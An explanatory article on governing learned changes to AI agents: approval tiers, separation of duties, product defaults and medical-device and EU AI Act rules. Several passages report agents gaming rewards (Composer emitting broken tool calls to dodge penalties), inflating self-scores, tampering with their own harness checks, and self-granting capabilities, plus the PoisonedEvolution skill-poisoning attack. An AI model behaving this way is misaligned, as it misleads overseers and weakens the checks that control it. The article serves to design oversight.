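# Approving Learned Changes to AI Agents: Who May Promote Them, on What Evidence, and How to Record It

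## What a learned change is and how it reaches production

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, looking things up, taking actions and reacting to the results until it finishes a task. The harness is everything around the model that shapes the agent's behaviour: prompts, tools, code and orchestration. In the simplest arrangement, developers write the harness, train the model and release the two together, and the agent does not change until the next release. Many agents now change between releases. They save memories, write procedures for later use and draft new instructions from their own mistakes. Some developers also retrain the model on records of its use.

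A learned change is a change to an agent that comes from experience, feedback or training, outlives the task that produced it and affects other tasks. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 108 methods, distinguishes it from the work an agent produces. When a coding agent repairs a bug, the program changes, but the agent changes only if it keeps something from the repair and uses it later. A successful repair is poor evidence that the agent learned the right lesson, since it may have fixed the bug but drawn far too general a rule from it.

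Promotion means putting a learned change into force in production, where the agent does real work, and demotion means taking it out of force. An organisation that runs such an agent must decide who may promote which changes, and on what evidence.

### Kinds of learned change

Zhou and colleagues write the agent as a triple, A = (S, H, θ), where S stands for assets such as memories, skills and tools, H for the architecture that organises them, and θ for the model's weights. The triple lists these from shallowest to deepest. A deeper change tends to influence more decisions and is harder to trace and undo.

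Memories are among the shallowest learned changes. An agent writes them while it works, or a separate process writes them afterwards. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions, looks for recurring mistakes and shared preferences, and reorganises the memory store. The developer chooses whether the edits take effect automatically or wait for review. A memory affects the tasks that retrieve it, so its reach depends on which agents read the store. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a product in which several agents can share one store, and a company might make an organisation-wide store read-only while keeping each user's store writable. A wrong entry in a shared store can mislead every agent that reads it.

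A rule pairs a condition with an instruction or a correction, and applies to cases that meet the condition. Both people and software can write rules. Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, describes how Bugbot, Cursor's code reviewer, turns developers' downvotes and replies and human reviewers' comments into candidate rules. Bugbot continually evaluates each candidate against incoming code, activates it as favourable signals build up, and can disable an active rule that draws consistent complaints. Users have enabled learning in more than 110,000 code repositories, which has produced over 44,000 rules. They can edit or delete any rule, but Bugbot can activate one without prior approval.

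Skills are stored procedures that an agent can reuse on later tasks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) breaks a skill into a main instruction document, any supporting files or scripts, and the conditions for applying it. Experts write some skills by hand. Agents or pipelines distil others from past runs, build them on demand for the current task, or extract them from manuals and code repositories. A skill affects every task that uses it, and it can expand what the agent can do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that writes itself a "send bulk email" skill and so gains a capability its designers never intended. In *EvoAgent* (2026), a skill can name plugins that the system mounts whenever the agent loads the skill, so editing the skill's text can also change which tools the agent has. The system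 lets the agent propose skill changes but never write them directly.

A change to the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of every conversation, reaches every session at once. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line that told Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression. After release, engineers removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the line four days after shipping it. People wrote that line, but one drafted by an agent would have reached just as many sessions.

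A change to harness code likewise affects every later task that uses the changed part. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes an "Evolution Agent" that analyzes records of other agents' work and edits the conditions under which they run. It may revise a prompt template, make a tool definition more precise, reorder steps or change a permission rule.

The same Evolution Agent can add validators and regression tests, which changes how people judge later changes. Evaluators and guardrails are therefore learned changes too. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey that draws on 683 papers, that when the evaluator evolves along with the agent, a complete list of accepted updates can still miss drift, because the standard for accepting them has changed. Guardrails can also result from failures that never happened. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment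 called *Phantom Guardrails*, in which such failures led to persistent harness rules in 15 of 60 runs.

The deepest learned changes are to the model's weights, which a training process sets. Such a change can affect anything the model does. An adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers load on top of a base model, confines the change to the deployments that load it. Cursor retrains the full model behind its coding agent, Composer, on live use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each cycle collects billions of tokens of user interactions, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts the weights. The team then runs the new version against its evaluation suites and deploys it if it finds no significant regression. The cycle takes about five hours. They also describe a flaw in the feedback that became a flaw in the model.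 The pipeline used to discard examples that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to emit a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid the negative reward. The team now counts broken calls as failures.

Restoring an earlier version of a model's weights removes every change from the training run, not just the unwanted ones. That may be one reason why none of the fourteen self-evolving coding products that Zhou and colleagues catalogued is publicly documented as updating its deployed weights from experience with a particular code repository. Most change only memories, skills and context, and a few also change the harness.

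### Approving a change and approving an action

Most existing controls on agents apply to single actions, with a person or a policy allowing a particular email, command, or payment. *Layered Mutability* (2026), a framework for self-modifying agents, recommends that developers also "separate authorization to act from authorization to become."

A hypothetical company's agent processes 10,000 invoices a month and gets 2,000 of them wrong. The agent proposes a rule to accept invoices from approved vendors if the total is within 2% of the purchase order. A clerk who accepts one invoice for $10,150 against a $10,000 order makes a decision about $150. Whoever approves the rule accepts every future invoice that meets its conditions, including large ones and those from vendors approved next year. The clerk may never see those invoices, because the agent will accept them under the rule.

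Controls on actions can miss this kind of change altogether, because saving a memory or a rule moves no money and sends no message. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for agent memory, addresses this by requiring approval for the write itself. The system shows a reviewer the difference between the current memory and the proposed one, and commits the write only if the reviewer agrees. *Layered Mutability* reports an experiment in which an agent's behaviour had drifted, and restoring its visible instructions did not bring back the original behaviour because its memory had kept the drift. The experiment was deliberately modest and does not establish how common the effect is.

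An agent's actions may also still need approval after a change has been approved. Chen and colleagues hold that permission to store something does not settle what it may later influence, so the system has to check that when the agent uses it. The company in the example might approve the 2% rule and still require a person to release any payment above a certain sum.

### From proposal to demotion

A learned change passes through six stages: propose, test, review, promote, monitor and demote. The proposer, who may be a person or an agent, submits a specific edit with the cases that prompted it. Testing compares the agent with and without the edit, often by replay, which means rerunning recorded cases with the change applied to see what would have differed. The approver then receives an evidence package containing the test results, the sources of the change, its known failures and a plan for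 undoing it. The approver is a person with promotion authority, the right to approve that class of change. An organisation can define these classes by risk. Under separation of duties, nobody may approve a change they proposed. Once the change is live, staff or software monitor its results. If it does harm or goes out of date, they demote it by disabling, narrowing, replacing or deleting it. A promotion record links each of these decisions to its evidence and approver.

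The sequence comes from ordinary software releases, as Zhang (2026) makes explicit in *AgentDevel*. Zhang's pipeline runs the current agent, has a separate model describe the failures without seeing the agent's internals, and builds a single release candidate from the most common symptoms. The decision to promote depends on flips, which are cases that used to pass and now fail, or used to fail and now pass. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) applies a similar process inside a running system. The agent writes the update, and a separate runtime decides whether to keep it. The update has to improve the behaviour it targets without harming protected cases, which are recorded examples of what the agent already handles well. Each update moves from candidate to active to retired, and the runtime retests the whole set of accumulated updates as it grows.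 For model updates, *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026) also calls for reviewable evidence, a gate, and a way to roll back.

*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports a recommendation by Ponduru that puts the stages in a slightly different order: replay, sandbox, canary release (a trial on a small share of live traffic), independent review, then wider release. The reviewer sees live results before deciding, but an unreviewed change affects some real cases.

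Zhou and colleagues reduce the decision to one formula. With the time subscripts on the gate's inputs left out, it reads:

zₜ₊₁ = Apply(zₜ, u) if Gate(u; v, p, ρ) = 1; otherwise zₜ₊₁ = zₜ

Here zₜ is the lasting state of the product at time t, and u is the candidate change. The gate takes three inputs: v summarises the test results, p records where the change came from and under whose authority, and ρ sets the scope in which the change may apply. If the gate returns 1, the state changes. Otherwise the agent carries on as before, so production does not change if a test result is missing or an approver never replies.

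The gate in the formula may be automatic checks, a user's approval, company policy or a mixture, and products differ considerably. According to Zhou and colleagues, Google's Gemini CLI never applies an automatically extracted memory or skill without approval, while Claude Code writes memories for a repository immediately and leaves them open to inspection and editing. A single "approve" button can hide four separate decisions, which they complain products often combine: what to propose, whether the evidence holds beyond the case that produced it, who may authorise the change, and which users or repositories should receive it.

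### Usefulness is not permission

A-Evolve, a framework set out in *Position* (2026), relies almost entirely on test results to decide whether to commit an update. A verification step evaluates each proposed update and returns 0 or 1, and the system commits the update only on a 1. The framework also logs every proposal with its origin, which leaves room for human oversight.

Chen and colleagues object that passing tests does not give an update permission to be adopted. Their model of a self-evolving agent gives each candidate update an estimate of its usefulness and a separate condition for whether the system may adopt it. An update that worked on one task has, in their words, "evidence of usefulness, not permission for broader reuse." The bulk-email skill, for example, might send every message correctly and pass any test of whether it works, but the company may still not want its customer-service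 agent to have it.

Their best illustration takes a single sentence, "for this user, choose the fastest option even if it costs more", and moves it from place to place. On a web page it is an untrusted claim. In long-term memory it becomes a preference, and as a workflow policy it steers many later tasks. Inside a template for tool calls it can affect purchases and bookings. The wording is identical throughout, while the power it has over the agent grows with each move. Chen and colleagues reserve the word promotion for moves of this kind, where evidence from one episode takes on a more lasting, more general or more active role. (The sense here is narrower than going live, but in practice the two usually happen together.)

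They call a promotion safe only under four conditions. First, a person or system with the authority to do so has approved the new role. Second, the limits that applied to the original, such as its source and the users it concerned, still hold in the new setting. Third, nobody has discarded the evidence against it. Fourth, it is still possible to trace the source to the summaries, rules and copies derived from it. Test scores are relevant to the third condition but hardly to the others.

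Deliberate attacks strengthen the case. The survey describes *PoisonedEvolution*, an attack in which an outsider contributes task records that look recurrent, useful and general enough for the agent to turn them into a skill. Anyone who can make a change look useful can get it past a gate that measures only usefulness. Chen and colleagues do not claim that usefulness and safety generally conflict, and their four conditions are a conceptual test drawn from the literature rather than from an experiment. The distinction still seems right and is easy to apply, since the gate needs only an added input for authority that no test result can fill.

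If many of the agent's 2,000 monthly errors are rejections over trivial differences, the 2% rule will cut the error rate, and replay will show the reduction. But the rule will also let any approved vendor add up to 2% to a bill without anyone stopping the payment. Whoever is responsible for the company's payments has to decide whether to accept that risk, because a lower error rate doesn't show that it is acceptable.

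### A worked system: Agent Gym

*AGENT GYM* (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google Cloud system that runs most of this lifecycle, with open-source code for processing invoices. The system treats the working agent as a black box and doesn't change it. Learned rules in a separate downstream layer correct the agent's output, and the system keeps both the original and corrected versions.

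A change begins when a business expert, who need not be a programmer, describes in ordinary language what the agent got wrong in a case. A language model then drafts a new rule from that description, the case data, the existing rules and a written rules book. The rule's conditions are built from a fixed set of 21 operators, such as "equals", "contains" or a numeric comparison, so whether the rule applies never depends on a model's judgement. The correction may be a plain edit to one field or may call a model to work out the right values.

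Code then puts the draft through three checks:

1. The rule must have a valid structure, or schema.
2. It must match the case that prompted it. If it does not, the model broadens the conditions.
3. It should not match other cases by accident. Agent Gym runs the conditions over a sample of existing cases, and if it finds unintended matches, the model adds narrowing conditions such as a vendor name or an amount range.

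The cycle runs up to three times. If unintended matches remain after that, the expert sees the rule with a warning. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues stress that the loop is implemented in code rather than in the model's instructions, so the model cannot skip it. No rule takes effect until the expert approves it. The system then checks for conflicts with existing rules, backs up the whole rule base, and stores the new rule with the approver's name, the date, the cases it was meant for, and the section of the rules book it relates to. Each rule also has a switch that turns it off without deleting it.

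The paper goes too far in describing the loop as a guarantee that rules are correct. The three checks show only which sampled cases a rule would affect, not whether its correction in those cases is right, and a sample can miss a case that matters.

Approval authority has two levels. Experts may approve rules that correct particular kinds of case. Permanent changes to the rules book, the master configuration or the agent's own logic need administrative approval from several stakeholders. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues call this separation of duties, but it separates two classes of change rather than two people, since the expert who asks for a lower-level rule also approves it. They do suggest that an administrator or senior manager should sometimes give a second approval.

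Much of the lifecycle is not yet implemented. When a rule fires so often that it reveals a persistent fault in the agent, the design calls for moving the fix into the agent and retiring the rule, but the current code does not automate this step. It also has no review queues, per-rule performance tracking or expiry policy, so monitoring and demotion depend on people remembering to check. The paper presents a working implementation with a test suite in a single domain, but it reports no accuracy results and so does not show how many errors the learned rules correct or introduce.

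The invented 2% rule would cause problems for both the checks and the levels of authority. Many past invoices will fall within 2% of their orders, and the third check would treat those matches as collateral, even though the rule is meant to cover them. The model would start adding vendor names and amount ranges to the rule, and the expert would end up with either a much narrower rule or a warning. The authority problem is harder. Agent Gym's rules book is where a company writes down its thresholds, so adding a 2% tolerance there would need several people's approval. The same tolerance would need only one person's approval if it were written as a correction rule in the downstream layer, even though it would have the same effect on payments.

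## Sorting changes by risk and naming who may approve them

Suppose an agent proposes 100 learned changes a month. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take a manager nearly 17 hours, and most of the changes will be trivial. Approving them all unread is no better, since one may be the rule that decides which invoices the company pays. Organisations therefore sort changes into tiers by risk, let software approve the lowest tier, and have people review the rest. They must also decide whose approval each tier needs.

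### Four questions that decide the tier

Zhou and colleagues tie the strictness of the gate to a change's reach, meaning the range of users and tasks it can affect. A fact about one repository can enter memory after light checks if the agent checks it again on retrieval. A revised tool or harness may need integration tests, trials on tasks that weren't used to write the change, and a way to roll back.

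A change is reversible if staff can both remove it and repair what it did while it was in force. Even removal can be hard. Zhou and colleagues describe evidence that deleting harmful skills may recover only part of the lost performance, because later skills have already inherited the errors. How hard the repair is depends on the work. An engineer can switch off a bad payment rule in seconds, but someone still has to get back the money it released to vendors.

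A change adds authority if it gives the agent new tools, new data or the autonomy to complete more decisions without a person. The remaining question is whether the change weakens a safeguard, such as a spending limit, a test or a log.

The worst answer to the four questions should set a change's tier. An average would place an edit that removes one vendor's payment limit near the bottom, because the edit reaches few invoices and an engineer can reverse it quickly. The tier should not depend on an edit's length or the file that holds it. In Agent Gym, the same tolerance needs one approval or several depending on where someone stores it, and tiers based on effect would remove that inconsistency.

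Proposers benefit from a low risk tier because it means less work and a faster answer. They should be free to argue for a low tier, but someone else should assign it. That person should classify related proposals together, because otherwise a large change can be approved as a series of small ones.

### The AWS tiers and a scheme for US finance

AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* is part of the Agentic AI Lens, Amazon Web Services' guidance on running agents. (SME stands for subject-matter expert.) It sets out three tiers:

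| Tier | What it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1, low risk | Minor prompt wording, logging settings and similar edits that cannot materially alter behaviour | Automated validation |
| 2, medium risk | New tool integrations, structural changes to prompts, adjusted model parameters | Automated validation and peer review |
| 3, high risk | More autonomy, new categories of tool, model changes, modified guardrails | Automated validation and approval by several stakeholders, including the technical lead and the business owner |

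Automated validation comes first in every tier, so reviewers spend no time on changes that fail it. It includes minimum evaluation scores, regression tests, security scans and performance benchmarks.

Tier 1 is the weak point because it assumes that someone already knows an edit cannot materially alter behaviour. The line that capped the length of Claude Code's answers might have looked like a minor wording change, but Anthropic had to withdraw it. Limiting tier 1 to edits that reach few sessions is safer, because a wrong guess about their effect would do little harm. A line that enters every session would then start in tier 2, however harmless it looks.

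AWS's examples also leave out memories, learned rules and skills, so a company has to assign those to tiers by their effects. A skill that records the usual order of steps in a shared task might belong in tier 2, while one that adds a new category of tool belongs in tier 3.

*Agent Blueprint Promotion Gates* (2026), a practitioner's playbook for US financial firms, assigns each agent, rather than each change, to a governance zone. Zone 3 has stricter requirements than Zone 2. An agent must pass four gates between design and production. At the last, a Zone 2 agent needs the business owner's approval. A Zone 3 agent needs approval from the compliance officer, a change advisory board (a committee that reviews changes to production systems) and, if the agent deals with customers, the legal team. Staff must also have shown that they can restore the previous version.

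The zones account for what the agent is used for, which the AWS tiers leave out. A reworded prompt matters more in an agent that pays invoices than in one that books meeting rooms. But if every update to a Zone 3 agent had to pass all four gates, a spelling correction would go to the same board as a new permission to make payments. The two schemes work better together. The agent's zone can set the lowest tier for any change to it, and the content of the change can raise that tier.

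### What coding agents do by default

Anthropic, Google (*Auto Memory*), GitHub, OpenAI (*Memories*) and Nous Research (*Skills System*) describe what five coding agents do with the memories and skills they write for themselves.

| Product | Default | Approval before a change takes effect | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Off (experimental) | The user approves each draft | One project, or one user's projects |
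| Claude Code | On in local sessions | None | One project on one machine |
| GitHub Copilot | On for individual plans; an administrator must enable it for an organisation | None from the repository's owner | Repository facts reach everyone who uses Copilot Memory there |
| OpenAI Codex (May 2026) | Off | None described | One user's local files |
| Hermes Agent | The agent can create, edit and delete skills | Only if the user turns on write approval | One profile, plus any shared folder the agent can write to |

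Gemini CLI has the strictest gate of the five. A background agent reads past sessions that have at least ten user messages and have been idle for three hours. It drafts memory edits and skills and leaves them in an inbox. It cannot touch active memory files, settings or credentials. The gate covers only what this agent infers. When a user explicitly tells Gemini CLI to remember something, it can write to the memory file directly.

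Fewer people now have access to that gate. Lyalin and Mullen (2026) announced in *An important update* that Gemini CLI would stop serving consumer accounts on 18 June 2026, though enterprise licences and paid API keys would still work. Consumers were to move to Antigravity, which appears to have the opposite default. In *Knowledge Items*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user called live4golf asked how to turn on the product's stored knowledge and was told that Antigravity creates and updates it automatically, with nothing to enable. However, live4golf's knowledge tab was still empty after six weeks of use, so the thread is weak evidence of what the product does.

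Claude Code and Codex both separate private notes from team instructions. Claude writes its notes during a session and shows the user a message such as "Saved 2 memories". The notes stay on the machine where Claude wrote them. Instructions for the whole team go in a separate file, CLAUDE.md, which developers share through version control and can therefore review like any other code. For Codex, OpenAI advises teams to keep required guidance in checked-in documentation and to treat memories as a local aid to recall.

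Copilot lets the agent write to shared memory. A repository fact can come from the activity of any user who has write access and has Copilot Memory turned on, and it is then available to everyone else who uses the feature in that repository. GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion scope and the Copilot CLI* (2026) describes a permission prompt that now shows whether an entry will be personal or visible to all contributors. This helps the person who sees the prompt, but that person may not own the repository. Facts can also come from pull requests that the team closed without merging, and Copilot relies on a later check against the code to keep those facts out of use.

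In the memory system described in Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*, deleting a shared fact takes more authority than creating one. Only someone with administration access to the repository can delete a shared fact, and the deletion applies to everybody. A user who asks the agent to forget a fact only downvotes it. For most learned changes, it would be safer to do the opposite and let few people promote a change but many demote it.

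Hermes Agent treats outside skills more strictly than its own. A user must mark a repository as trusted before the agent loads the skills inside it, and a scanner quarantines any that look dangerous. Skills that the agent writes itself need approval only if the user has turned on that requirement. The checks on outside skills protect against a malicious repository, but an attack like *PoisonedEvolution* works through the skills that an agent writes itself.

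### Automatic promotion of small changes

The best argument for skipping approval is that people review poorly when they have to approve 100 changes a month. AWS warns that requiring human sign-off on every change slows a team down and gives staff a reason to bypass the process. A reviewer who has approved 99 trivial requests with little thought may well approve an important one the same way.

Delay also has a drawback, because agents can't use a learned fact while it waits for approval. GitHub (2026) describes a log format that Copilot's code reviewer has learned from a repository. Another agent can apply the format to new code, and Copilot CLI can use it to find the right entries while a developer is debugging.

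For facts that go out of date, a check when the fact is used can also be better than an approval in advance, because the code may change after a reviewer accepts the fact. Copilot stores each repository fact with citations to the supporting code, and checks those citations against the current branch before relying on the fact. GitHub's biggest concern was outdated, wrong or malicious memories, so its engineers stress-tested the system by planting facts that contradicted the code.

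This kind of check needs something to compare the memory with. An agent can catch a false claim about a log format by reading the code, but nothing in a repository would show that "this team prefers quick fixes to thorough ones" is false. Copilot can use only its own judgement to decide whether personal preferences still apply. Similarly, an invoice agent couldn't learn from any file whether its company is willing to overpay vendors by 2%.

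The risk from small changes also accumulates. If each change independently has a 1% chance of doing harm and the agent adopts 100 a month, the chance of at least one harmful change that month is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Zhou and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which retrieving similar memories led agents to produce similar outputs, so errors in the memories spread. Adding and deleting memories selectively worked better than letting the store grow without limit. The needless rules in *Phantom Guardrails* persisted because the loop could add rules but never removed them. These findings are a stronger argument against keeping every memory and rule than against automatic approval, since software can do some of the selecting.

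On balance, automatic promotion is reasonable for a change that affects one person or project, adds no authority, touches no safeguard and is easy to delete. The change should also have an expiry date and some independent way to check it. If the agent later turns a memory promoted this way into a shared rule, that is a new change and needs its own tier. Reading a random ten of the 100 automatically promoted changes each month would take a manager 100 minutes and show whether any belonged in a higher tier.

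### Who should hold the authority

A committee knows more than one person and is harder to pressure, but it meets on a schedule, and each member may assume that another has read the evidence. A named person answers sooner and can explain the decision a year later, but may be ill-informed, absent or wrong. Most companies will do best with named people for ordinary changes. If a committee decides on changes in the highest risk tier, one member should still sign for each decision.

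*Agent Blueprint Promotion Gates* shows how easily responsibility can become unclear. It gives the final approval of a Zone 2 agent to the business owner in one table and to a manager in another. In a company that adopted both tables, the owner and the manager could each leave the decision to the other. The playbook's responsibility chart also makes the developer accountable for the first two gates, which a developer could fairly read as permission to sign off their own design. Yet the playbook cites the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting, as a reason to separate duties in promotion approvals.

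An engineer can tell whether a change does what its description promises and whether the team can remove it. The business owner, who answers for the results of the work, can tell whether the company wants it. The evidence tends to be more useful for the engineer's judgement. Of the 108 methods that Zhou and colleagues annotated, 99 learn from execution outcomes such as test results, and only five from human judgements such as code review. An engineer reviewing the 2% rule alone might approve it because the error rate fell, and a business owner reviewing alone might approve a sensible policy without noticing that its conditions match the wrong invoices.

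AWS requires both approvers in tier 3. Two approvers help if each has a separate question to answer. If both vouch for the whole change, each may rely on the other to review it carefully, so that neither does. The pairing also fails if one approver reports to the other, because the junior one will rarely disagree.

Separation of duties is less obvious when an agent writes the change. If only the agent counts as the proposer, a clerk can ask for a rule and then approve it. The policy should therefore treat anyone who requested the change or edited the draft as a proposer too. The agent should not judge its own work either. Zhou and colleagues cite experiments in which agents kept giving themselves near-perfect scores while their performance in a sealed deployment test stayed low or got worse. An outside audit that could accept or reject each change improved results across six models.

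The rule matters most when a change affects other people. A developer who accepts a note into a private memory store both proposes and approves the change, but it affects nobody else. In a team of two, each can approve the other's changes, but they may start trading favours, so someone outside the team should review a few of the changes.

Shared accounts defeat separation of duties. If three people sign in as "finance-admin", the record cannot show which of them approved a rule or whether the same person proposed it. An agent that works through a clerk's login may also be able to approve changes as that clerk. Each approver needs a personal account that no agent can use, and the deployment system has to enforce this.

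Some approvers cannot really refuse, for example because the proposer is their boss or the company has already announced the release date. Vague standards also make refusal difficult, because an approver facing a deadline can offer only a personal opinion. AWS lists checkpoints without pass criteria among its common mistakes, because they leave approvers with no objective standard and produce inconsistent decisions. Approvers need written criteria and a different manager from the proposer. Their refusal should stand unless somebody with higher authority overrules it in writing. If an approver has refused nothing all year, someone should check whether the proposals were all good.

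### Absence, expiry and emergencies

A change that waits for days on an absent approver may get lost, or staff may go around the process. AWS recommends a timeout, after which a low-risk change is approved automatically and a higher-risk one goes to a backup approver. The automatic approval is hard to justify, because tier 1 changes do not need a person's approval and in tier 2 the timeout would remove the peer review. It also reverses the safer default, which is to leave the agent unchanged if nobody replies. A low-risk proposal can lapse, and the agent can submit it again.

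The company should name deputies before anyone is away and give them the same training as the approvers they replace. A deputy's power should begin with a recorded absence and end on a set date, and the deputy should not be able to pass it on. Without these limits, a proposer can wait until the more lenient of the two is in charge. Like approvers, deputies may not approve their own proposals, and if both the approver and the deputy are away, the change must wait.

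Authority to approve changes should expire each year unless renewed, because people change jobs. Otherwise, an engineer who moved to another team in March may still be approving prompt changes in November.

Approvals can also expire. Copilot deletes a memory after 28 days without use, which clears out clutter, but successful validation and use can reset the timer. This would work badly for a payment rule, because a rule that fires 100 times a day would never lapse, however wrong it was. A fixed end date would make someone look at it again. Guardrails should be an exception and stay in force past the date until a person has reviewed them, because letting them lapse would give the agent freedom that nobody had decided to give it.

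AWS warns that people bypass heavy approval processes in emergencies, so emergencies need a separate route. Demoting a change usually returns the agent to behaviour the company had already accepted, so many people should be able to do it alone and immediately. AWS makes automatic rollback the default when quality falls below a set threshold after release. But removing a guardrail takes away protection, so it should need the same approval as any other change that loosens controls.

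Emergency promotion should be much narrower. A named person on call might promote a small fix for 72 hours, after which it lapses unless the usual approvers accept it. Without a deadline, staff will learn that calling something an emergency is the fastest way to get it approved. A company can watch for this by comparing the number of emergency promotions with the number of actual incidents.

### Authority over the gate itself

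The gate consists of the tier definitions, the tests, the pass marks, the timeouts and the list of approvers. A change to any of these affects every later proposal, so it belongs in the top tier whatever its size.

Zhou and colleagues argue that whatever writes or evaluates an update must have no way to loosen, unnoticed, the checks that the update has to pass. They cite an audit of real self-improvement runs that found harness tampering in several systems. Such edits can persist in the lineage of the final best-scoring agent. A candidate may score better because it has changed the logging or validation rather than because it solves more problems.

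People face the same temptation, since a team with a late release can lower a pass mark or move a change down a tier, and every approval after that will follow the rules. The teams that send changes through the gate should therefore not control it. A senior finance or risk executive, working with an engineer who can tell whether the tests still work, is a better owner than internal audit. If auditors controlled the gate, they would be inspecting their own decisions. Changes to the gate should be approved under its existing rules, and a team should not be able to relax the rules for a proposal already under review.

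### Placing the 2% rule

Though only one line long, the invented 2% rule is risky on all four questions. It applies to every invoice from an approved vendor. If 4,000 invoices a month qualify and their orders average $5,000, vendors could overbill by as much as 4,000 × $5,000 × 2% = $400,000 a month. An engineer can switch the rule off but cannot recall money already paid. The rule also gives the agent the power to accept invoices that a clerk would have checked, and it loosens the company's control on overpayment. Either of these last two effects would be enough to put the rule in tier 3.

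The company could fill in its authority table like this, with a person's name and an end date beside each role:

| Change class | Proposer | Approver | Deputy | Who may demote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1: one clerk's display preferences | Agent | None; automated checks only | None | That clerk |
| Tier 2: how the agent reads a field, such as a vendor's date format | Agent or clerk | Accounts payable supervisor | Another supervisor | Any accounts payable clerk or the on-call engineer |
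| Tier 3: payment rules, including the 2% rule | Agent or clerk | Head of accounts payable and technical lead, both | Financial controller for the first, senior engineer for the second | Either approver or the on-call engineer, alone |
| Tier 3: guardrails, such as the sum above which a person must release a payment | Any employee | Head of accounts payable and technical lead, both | Financial controller for the first, senior engineer for the second | Both approvers together |
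| The gate: tiers, tests, pass marks and approvers | Any employee | Chief financial officer and head of engineering, both | None; the change waits | Either approver, but only to restore a stricter version |

If a clerk asks for the 2% rule and the agent drafts it, both count as proposers. The head of accounts payable decides whether the company will tolerate the overbilling, and the technical lead confirms that the rule's conditions match the intended invoices and that the off switch works. If the head of accounts payable had asked for the rule, the financial controller would decide instead.

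They might refuse the draft and suggest capping the difference at $25. That would cut the largest possible loss to $100,000 a month and send the $10,150 invoice back to a clerk. The capped rule would still belong in tier 3, because the agent would still accept some invoices by itself. A version that only marked invoices as probable matches for a clerk to accept could go in tier 2.

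## Meeting the laws and sector rules on changing an AI system

A company's authority table lists who approves a change internally, but laws and regulators can add requirements depending on what the agent does. A supplier that retrains software for reading medical scans may need a regulator's permission, and an employer that changes a hiring agent may need to have it reassessed. Bank supervisors and the White House have also issued documents on AI controls, but these have much less legal force. Almost none of these rules were written with self-editing agents in mind, so applying them to a learned change often takes some interpretation.

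### Medical devices: approving a plan instead of each change

In the United States, much AI software that counts as a medical device needs clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale. A significant change ordinarily needs a new submission, which is awkward for a model retrained every few months. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker describe future changes so that the FDA can authorise them along with the device. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

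The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Vecchione explains in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that a plan has three parts: a description of the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact.

Suppose a program marks suspected lung nodules on CT scans. Its maker's description might cover retraining on scans from two new brands of scanner. The method would specify where the new data come from, how the maker retrains the model, which tests the new version must pass and how the update reaches hospitals. If the new version must find at least 92% of the nodules in a held-out set, the maker cannot use the plan to release a version that finds 91%. The impact assessment covers the risks of each modification, alone and combined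 with the others, and how the method controls those risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release versions that follow it without a new marketing application for each one, according to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*. If the plan does not describe a change, the ordinary rules apply, and the maker must work out whether the change needs a new submission. A new intended use, such as diagnosing pneumonia with the nodule finder, does not belong in a plan. Loosening the plan, for example by lowering the 92% to 88%, would generally need a new submission, because the FDA authorised the test along with the change.

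The statute is binding, and a maker that departs from its authorised plan loses the exemption. But FDA headed the 2024 version of its advice on how to write a plan "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations".

For agents, the main difficulty is that the maker must foresee the changes a plan will cover. The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific modifications that the maker can test. Retraining for two new scanners fits that description, but adopting whatever rules an agent learns from radiologists' corrections probably does not, because nobody could say in advance what to test. A maker might still get approval for a narrow range of changes, such as letting the software adjust its alarm threshold for each hospital within fixed limits.

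### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk AI systems. Some are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring. Others are products, or safety components of products, covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must put it through a conformity assessment before sale or use. The assessment checks it against the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy.

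A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, sets out the definition in Article 3(23), which amounts to:

substantial = not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment AND (affects compliance OR changes the intended purpose)

The Act is not entirely clear on whether a change must actually affect compliance or whether it is enough that it might. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes changes that "may affect" compliance, while the definition refers to changes that do affect it.

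In Schnurr's example, a retailer buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. Its human resources department later uses the system to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it their performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. These changes are probably a substantial modification, because the purpose has changed and nobody assessed the new data or feature.

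Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the model on the past year's applications, or the vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer one. The department might change the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's settings page, which changes no code or training data but may change the system's risks. Schnurr thinks that how to classify each change depends largely on what the initial assessment anticipated. If an agent adjusted its own weights after watching recruiters' choices, the same question would arise with every adjustment.

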